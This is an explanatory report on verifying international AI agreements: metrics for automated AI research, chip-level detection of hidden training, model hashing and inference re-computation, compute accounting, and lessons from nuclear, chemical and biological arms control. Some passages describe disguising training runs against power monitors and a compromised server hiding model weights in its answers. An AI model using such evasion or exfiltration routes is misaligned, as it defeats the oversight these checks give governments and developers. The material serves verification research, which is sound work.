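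The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges both the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. A different model or a stricter reading of "leads" might give another number. Comparing two companies' figures would be even harder because they keep different records and divide work into tasks differently.

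The index also measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much faster research goes. Suppose people lead 100 tasks, and Claude then leads another 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share would be 26%, but important research might be no faster. Conversely, if Claude sped up the few tasks that delay everything else, research could go much faster even if Claude's share were small.

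OpenAI tracks how often a person has to step in while its agents work. This rate should fall as agents improve, but it can also fall because supervisors pay less attention or give the agents easier tasks. To interpret a drop, an outsider would need to know how hard the tasks were and how closely people were watching.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and advise using several together, because each can be misleading on its own. The table lists five that relate most directly to the pace of research.

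| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Main weakness | Sensitivity for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Less compute needed for the same score | Does not identify the cause | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report saving more time | Subjective | Low |
| Researchers' time | More time spent directing and reviewing AI | Time spent is a poor guide to output | Low to moderate |
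| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | May stay high until automation is nearly complete | Moderate to high |
| AI's role in major decisions | Managers adopt AI recommendations almost unchanged | Staff may understate AI's role | High |

Compute efficiency is the most useful of these for measuring hidden software gains. A developer knows its own training compute and methods, so it could avoid much of the guesswork in outside estimates. It might have to pay to train extra models for comparison, and it would still have trouble separating the contribution of AI agents from other causes. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing an industry average, which would reveal less about any one company.

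A regulator would also need to decide how to act on these metrics. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes them as lagging proxies for automation and notes that Anthropic has not proposed a threshold that would trigger limits. If the index rose from 26% to 60%, no rule would require the company to change anything.

### Who could check the figures?

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants companies to publish far more of this information. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for public disclosure of how AI progress works, how well AI can automate research tasks and how far each company has automated its own research. They argue that, except for some recent breakthroughs, publishing industry-level technical facts would help competitors little, because leading American and Chinese developers probably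 already know most of them. There is a precedent for such openness, since OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020.

They do not want the law to require this disclosure. They think Congress should instead require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Keeping the disclosure voluntary protects trade secrets, but it lets companies decide whether to share the figures most useful for estimating software progress. Voluntary transparency has declined recently, so outsiders could expect to receive only some of these figures.

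Embedded evaluators are in the best position to check what a company publishes, and Anthropic plans to have them monitor metrics such as its index. They could rate a random sample of tasks themselves and compare their ratings with Claude's. With a sample of 400 tasks, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points. The comparison would reveal biased ratings, but the evaluators would also have to confirm that the company's records included all its research.

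A regulator could do the same if the law gave it access. Chinese regulators already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. But the rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, and they don't give independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a developer while it trains a model.

None of this would satisfy a rival government. METR, Apollo and Accenture work inside American companies by agreement with them, so officials in Beijing would have little reason to trust their word. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both supply auditors to examine the code and records directly. Each country would then have to let the other's auditors see some of its most valuable commercial secrets.

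## What can be verified once inspectors have access to the chips?

Inspectors with access to the chips could check some narrow claims about how a developer uses them, and researchers have begun to measure how reliable these checks are. The best results so far come from single chips, small models and simulations. The checks cover what the chips ran and for how long, but not how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP.

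Inspectors need a more specific claim to check than a promise to develop AI responsibly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists some, for instance that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests. Amodo, which builds verification equipment, says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one claim.

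### "These chips run only inference"

An agreement might let a site serve existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could distinguish the two activities by how the chips' power use changes over time. In each training step, a chip processes some examples, calculates how to adjust the model's weights, and then updates them. The update involves a lot of reading and writing to memory but little arithmetic, so the chip's power use dips briefly. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't cause this dip.

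In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, then trained a classifier on labelled examples. The classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

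Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but no examples of training. Inspectors using this method would first record the chip's supply current while it does only what the operator has declared, such as idling, reading prompts and generating text. A program learns the patterns in this recording and then flags any five-second window that looks different. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are flagged. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

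A cheaper option is to use the sensors already inside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of chip. But the operator controls the software that reports them, so the method would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

Inspectors might also be allowed only one power meter for a whole building. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to track this rhythm even when it drifts, but tests it only on simulated data.

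| Study | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy over three kinds of work | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule | Part of the 3% error |
| Kimpson | One H200 running a small model | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | One in 8.8 hours |
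| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest cases | 3.06% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected within a day | 1% per five minutes; 0.1% per day-long run |

Disguising a run also slows training, by 28% to 69% for the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested. In small experiments, the disguise that worked best against the building's meter raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

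False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. If every chip in a site of 100,000 raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain, since a single alarm is too little evidence to establish it. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as should happen during a large training run, but none of these studies tested this on a real cluster.

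Kimpson's method also needs a reliable recording of the declared work. When the recording left out idling, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so inspectors would soon notice the mistake. Other faults can keep the monitor from raising an alarm when it should, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know to be training, but this exposes only some of these faults.

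Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could still carry answers to users, which are short, but chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of weight adjustments at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. A link limited to one megabyte a second could carry hundreds of thousands of tokens of text every second, but would take more than two days to send that set once. Inspectors would need physical access but no access to code. Better methods of training across distant sites could make the limit less effective.

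Even if a site's chips run only inference, as claimed, they can still help to improve the next model. Developers use inference to generate text for distillation, to produce the attempts that reinforcement learning rewards, and to run research agents.

### "This is the model that was evaluated"

Suppose a model has passed a safety test and its developer promises to deploy only that model. Inspectors could check this by comparing the hashes of the tested and deployed models. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.

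A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip, can calculate the hash of the model it has loaded and sign a report with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors would check the signature and compare the hash with the one from the evaluation. Nvidia already sells chips with such a feature, called Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this check to be available soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false reports.

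Inspectors can also check a model by recomputing some of its answers. This is difficult because tiny rounding differences can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers.

Their solution uses the way models normally pick a token at random. The model gives each possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. If the developer and the inspectors start from the same random seed, they get the same random numbers. The inspectors run the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculate, for each token:

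**discrepancy = highest total − total of the token in the answer**

The discrepancy is zero if both sides pick the same token, and small if they differ only because of rounding. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. The method adds almost no work for the developer, and inspectors can check an answer faster than the model wrote it because they process all its tokens at once.

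The inspectors need a copy of the model. If the model is closed, that copy would have to stay in a facility that both sides trust. The inspectors learn only about the answers they sample, and nothing about other work on the same chips.

This method can also be used to stop models from leaving a monitored site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a compromised server that hides pieces of the weights in its answers. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's check would make the theft take at least 200 times as long. The abstract gives the false-positive rate as 1%, but the body gives it as 0.01%, a difference that would matter greatly at a site with millions of answers a day.

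Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it, would give a stronger guarantee. But Karvonen and colleagues report that one such system would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

### "This run used the declared code and data"

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating small parts of it, a method known as proof-of-learning, which *SciCheck* (2026) adapts for scientific research. In a treaty it might work like this:

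1. Before training, the developer gives inspectors hashes of its code, its data and the model's starting weights.
2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and hands over the hash.
3. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some segments of the run at random.
4. For each segment, the developer produces the starting checkpoint and the data. The inspectors repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

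Because the developer has already handed over the hashes, it cannot change its records once it knows which segments the inspectors have picked. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspectors repeat n of them:

**chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Suppose that developer A's run of 10²⁶ FLOP consists of 100,000 equal segments, and inspectors repeat 300 of them, chosen at random. They have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment if 1% of the segments are false, but only a 0.3% chance if a single segment is. Repeating 300 segments takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. This is a small fraction of the original run's compute, but the two sides would need a sizeable data centre that both trust.

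Different chips also produce slightly different results, so inspectors must allow some tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) sets this tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ across types of hardware. The method detects only departures large enough to show up in the calculated weight adjustments.

Saving full checkpoints of a large model takes a lot of storage. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that instead records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update and repeats only a few updates. Inspectors can also use the record to check whether the developer trained on a particular piece of data. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest run took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

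These overheads are low enough to be practical, but frontier models are much larger. Liu and Sharma designed the system to let scientists trust each other's results. Its fast version assumes that trainers can't tamper with a protected program on their own computers, which a rival state would probably not accept. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-running.

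Cryptographic proof of an entire training run is still too slow to be practical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), because every training step adds to what the developer must prove. The paper's own method proves facts about the finished model instead.

### "This run stayed below the limit"

To check a FLOP total, inspectors have to rule out work that the developer did not report. Scher and Thiergart call the procedure compute accounting. The developer keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as many entries as they can, and the developer then has to show that the unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

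Take a site with 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In a year, they can perform:

30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the limit for any one model is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hidden run of that size would need only 2.6% of the site's time. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of that time, which is difficult if their tools misclassify 2% or 3% of the work. They also can't tell whether the declared work filled the hours in the register unless they know how fast it should run.

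Software progress makes the accounting harder. If a new method halves the compute needed for a dangerous capability, a hidden run could reach it with 1.3% of the site's time. Scher and Thiergart list advances in algorithms and distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

A more ambitious proposal, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. Whenever the chip passes on a result, the processor would add a receipt recording how much computation went into that result. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting weights and add up the computation they record. The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data.

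Such receipts might solve part of the distillation problem because they would cover a model's outputs as well as its weights. A rule could then count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, provided the teacher ran on the same kind of hardware. The system is only a proposal, but Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Some related ideas are even less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that nobody has built a prototype of a system in which several parties must each approve a training run with a cryptographic key.

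*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on an internet forum, argues that for most plausible rules, FLOP totals and the split between training and inference reveal little about whether a developer is complying. It proposes devices that copy the traffic between chips and give inspectors only hashes of it. The developer would keep the traffic itself, and inspectors could later demand random samples for analysis in a sealed facility. The target cost is below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

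### Six layers of verification

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend combining them. Their working paper, published in July 2025 by the research organisation RAND, describes six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Smallest margin of error | States must trust the chips and their suppliers |
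| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up | Can be added to existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
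| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready now | Depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence | States spy on each other | Needs no permission | Third parties cannot easily check it |

If each of three layers misses 30% of violations and they fail independently, only 2.7% of violations (0.3³) get past all three. The draft on network taps adds that a state that wants to cheat secretly has to evade every layer every time, because a single detection is enough to expose it.

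However, the layers may not be fully independent. Inspectors would probably use trusted computers to analyse data from both the taps and the sensors, so the same flaw in those computers could weaken both layers. More layers also produce more false alarms. If three layers each raise a false alarm in 5% of honest inspections, and these alarms are independent, about 14% of honest inspections will trigger at least one. The draft therefore calls for states to agree beforehand how to investigate an alarm, so that they can tell a technical fault from a violation.

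Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out the small experiments behind many algorithmic advances. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

### What the main reports recommend

Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, rely most on access. They argue that if governments let inspectors into data centres, physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. The July 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues instead recommends building simple, single-purpose verification hardware for data centres, as well as a data centre that both sides have inspected, where they could run checks on secret material without revealing it. The report assumes that the rules may have to cover even military and intelligence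 uses of AI, where states are least likely to admit foreign inspectors.

The reports also differ on how much sensors could reveal. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify a capable state's activities from power use, but more promising if inspectors could first record the permitted work. Kimpson's experiment follows that suggestion, and its results are better than their caution implied. But Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it, as a state would.

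The newest of these papers is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the usual meaning of these terms, the first would include auditors and interviews, the second re-running and cryptographic proofs, and the third secure chips and sensors. The paper says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, but unlike the Oxford report, it does not claim that a full system is a few years away. It also discusses how the two countries could develop the mechanisms so that both trust the result, since neither is likely to accept equipment that the other designed alone.

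### Does access to the training code reveal efficiency?

Suppose inspectors have verified all four claims for developers A and B from the first section. Each developer trained one model with the declared code and data, used 10²⁶ FLOP and deployed the model it had tested. B's methods are twice as efficient as A's, but the inspectors' records don't show this difference.

The records would still improve on outside estimates. Inspectors would know each model's training compute almost exactly, and they would know that the test scores came from the right model. If B's model scored higher than A's with the same compute, they could conclude that B's software was better, at least for that test and with that much effort to draw out the model's abilities. But they would find out only after B had trained the model.

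With the training code, inspectors could look for the cause beforehand. Reading the code might reveal an unfamiliar method, but not how much it helps. To measure that, they would have to train models with and without the method. A full-scale comparison would take another run as large as the original, which would break the agreement if it limits such runs. At a hundredth of the scale, each version would need 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s.

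The result might not apply at full scale if, as Gundlach's experiments suggested, some innovations save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. B's advantage may also come from its data, which inspectors would need as well, or from inference methods that do not appear in the training code. Inspectors who have the code can therefore run an experiment instead of guessing, but the experiment gives them only an estimate of B's advantage.

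Inspectors could more easily verify that the code has not changed. If the hashes of B's code and data match those from last year, B's training methods cannot have become more efficient, and inspectors do not have to measure how efficient they are. An agreement could freeze the methods, as a stricter version of MIRI's list of approved techniques. Developers would then need permission for every change, including bug fixes and safety improvements, and reviewers would again have to judge how much each change might increase capability.

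### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to such an agreement, have so far discussed much simpler measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces their new AI dialogue to the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

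The two leaders confirmed the plan in Washington in late September. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, the American announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

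Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman who called the talks an "important pathway" and said China was ready to continue them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

In November, Bessent said the United States had begun this work by establishing the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Public reports do not make clear whether the round of talks planned for November took place.

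None of these plans includes inspections. The incident channel would depend on each government reporting its own problems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. The exchange on testing comes closest to verification, because once the two governments agreed on how to test a model, they would next have to establish that the tested model was the one in use.

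## What do nuclear, chemical and biological verification teach?

Rival states have accepted inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's officials count missiles at their bases, and most countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure their nuclear material. Inspections work best when a weapon depends on a scarce material that takes a long time to make. They work badly for biological weapons, which a small team can develop with ordinary laboratory equipment. AI chips resemble nuclear material and algorithms resemble biological know-how, though both comparisons are imperfect.

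### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to let in enough inspectors because inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn things that would help their own side in a war. They use this to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money by doing so. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is not enough by itself, because a state could dispel that fear by letting in enough inspectors.

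In their model, state A monitors state B, which could arm in secret. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future benefits, B has no reason to cheat if:

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, G is what B gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. B loses the reward if A detects the effort. B also loses it if the effort succeeds, because the model assumes that new weapons become known at once.

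Suppose the reward is worth 10, success is worth 60 and an attempt costs 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, A must be able to detect at least 44% of unsuccessful efforts. If that chance rises to 15% and nothing else changes, A must detect 76%. Anything that speeds up secret work therefore requires closer monitoring, and hidden software gains could have this effect under an AI agreement.

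Monitoring can also reveal too much. The more A learns about B's forces, the more A might gain by attacking or by building weapons to exploit B's weaknesses. If A needs to see more than B can safely reveal, the two can't make a deal.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Most of the disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the security office that protected him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI developer that refuses to show inspectors its code may likewise be protecting secrets without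 having broken any rule.

Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Hashes and sealed computing facilities would serve the same purpose in an AI agreement.

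### Applying the theory to chips and algorithms

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors must look more closely to tell them apart. If armed forces and businesses use the technology for many purposes, closer inspection exposes more unrelated secrets. The table shows how states have dealt with each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
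|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits without inspections at first | Warships and combat aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear fuel plants: limits with intrusive inspections | Satellites since the 1970s, drones and cyberweapons: almost no limits |

A technology can move from one group to another. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger civilian rockets from well-known sites, so the Americans could tell the missiles from the rockets and stopped asking for inspections. Satellites moved the other way. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite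 to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s armies and shipping companies both relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

AI chips would be among the hardest cases to verify if an agreement limited only military AI. The same chip can train a medical model or one that finds targets for missiles, and inspectors would have to examine the work closely to tell which. If an agreement instead limited every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would need to know how much computation the chips did for each model, which would make chips more like nuclear fuel plants. Inspectors might still learn other secrets at a data centre that also serves banks or intelligence agencies, so Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

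Algorithms are harder to verify than nuclear material. One training method can produce models for almost any purpose, and developers reuse it in later products. Inspection is also riskier for the developer, because an inspector who understands a new algorithm well enough to judge it has learned the secret, whereas plutonium can be weighed without being taken away. Sealed computers could run some tests without showing anyone the code, but they could not easily answer open-ended questions, such as whether a method is new and useful.

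### Nuclear material: counting what states declare

Nuclear treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that verification concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

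Each state declares how much of this material it has and where. IAEA inspectors then check the accounts of each site, in a procedure known as material accountancy. For any period:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and has 590 kg left, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. If the plant measures its receipts only to within 0.5%, that measurement alone could be off by 10 kg, and the gap might be measurement error. Compute accounting has the same problem with chip time that inspectors cannot classify.

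The IAEA uses the significant quantity, its estimate of how much material a state needs for one bomb, to decide how large a gap matters. The significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the form of uranium that bombs use) in highly enriched uranium. According to Baker, critics argue that a state could make a bomb with half to an eighth as much.

Nuclear inspectors do not have to measure everything precisely. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a state taking a lot of material from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch it taking a little from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. It visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon a state could turn the material into a weapon. Between visits, it relies on cameras and on seals that show whether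 anyone has opened a container.

This system has a good record at the sites it covers. Baker found no case in about 50 years in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards.

### Iraq before 1991

States that wanted a bomb built secret sites. Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors saw nothing alarming at its declared sites, and the outside world discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that inspectors missed.

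The IAEA had not designed its inspections to find secret nuclear plants. Baker lists several reasons experts have given for this. Negotiators around 1970 assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, and that most countries could not build all the facilities needed for a bomb by themselves. They also thought governments would refuse to let inspectors search their territory, and they knew of no good way to do it.

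After 1991, the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as sampling surfaces for traces of nuclear material. It also negotiated the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must declare related activities, such as making centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and doing nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit the sites of these activities at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere in the country.

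The new powers helped in Iran, where samples from three undeclared sites contained uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. But few other states are known to have tested them. Baker considers the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons programmes. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states concerned. Inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies for tips on where to look.

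An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake, which might be harder to correct this time. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A hidden cluster of chips gives off heat and draws power while it runs, but once its owner has moved the chips, inspectors cannot swab the site to find out what they computed.

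### Chemical weapons: the problem of lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies to an industry much larger than nuclear power. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Because they can't track every dangerous chemical in the world, the treaty sorts the most relevant ones into three lists, called schedules:

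- Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and VX, and chemicals close to them, which have few peaceful uses.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics but was also a weapon in the First World War.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons and the plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors make routine visits to check these declarations. Chemical companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets during the visits. The system has worked well for declared weapons. In 2023 the United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it under OPCW supervision.

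Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the government that made it is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Inspectors may therefore have wide legal powers that governments are unwilling to use.

The schedules also leave gaps. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, but its routine checks depend mainly on the lists. These lists originally omitted Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Members added these agents only in 2019, a year after attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Chlorine is still unlisted because so many industries need it, though OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped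 it on civilians.

A list of forbidden algorithms would go out of date in the same way, and probably faster. MIRI's list of approved techniques avoids this problem. But the chemical industry could hardly work under such a rule, because it constantly develops new compounds, and AI developers change their methods just as routinely.

### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

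The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the programme's true size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had thus kept the programme's size secret for well over a decade, even though it employed tens of thousands of people, far more than the research staff of any AI company.

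Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would probably miss a determined cheat and would endanger the secrets of its drug companies and biological defence programme. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the proposed inspections would have been too weak to provide transparency and too intrusive for security.

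The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. In December 2022, its members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen it, including verification, but the group's December 2024 session ended without agreement. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty and would develop an AI verification system for it. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

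Several features of biology make a weapons ban hard to verify. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can switch between the two quickly. Inspectors cannot set a significant quantity, because a tiny sample can multiply into a large stock within days. A laboratory can also destroy its samples before inspectors arrive, and its staff will still know how to make more. The inspections of Iraq after 1991 were unusually strong, but Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq still hid most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

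### How far does compute resemble nuclear material?

Baker makes a qualified case for comparing AI chips to nuclear material. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, much as making a bomb takes kilograms of a rare material. Both have peaceful uses, both go through production steps that few organisations have mastered, and inspectors can account for both. Chips are easier to monitor because fewer companies can make advanced ones than can supply or process uranium. They also wear out, whereas hidden plutonium remains usable for generations.

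States have also accepted intrusions at least as serious as those an AI agreement might require. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Each stationed about 30 monitors at a few of the other's missile factories, where they lived nearby and checked vehicles at the gates. Hosts put a soft cover over a missile's warheads to hide their design while inspectors counted them. Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, if the rules covered only large-scale AI development. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

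Baker concludes that the main foreseeable obstacles to AI verification could become no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. This depends on two preparations that governments have yet to complete: affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system they can strengthen later.

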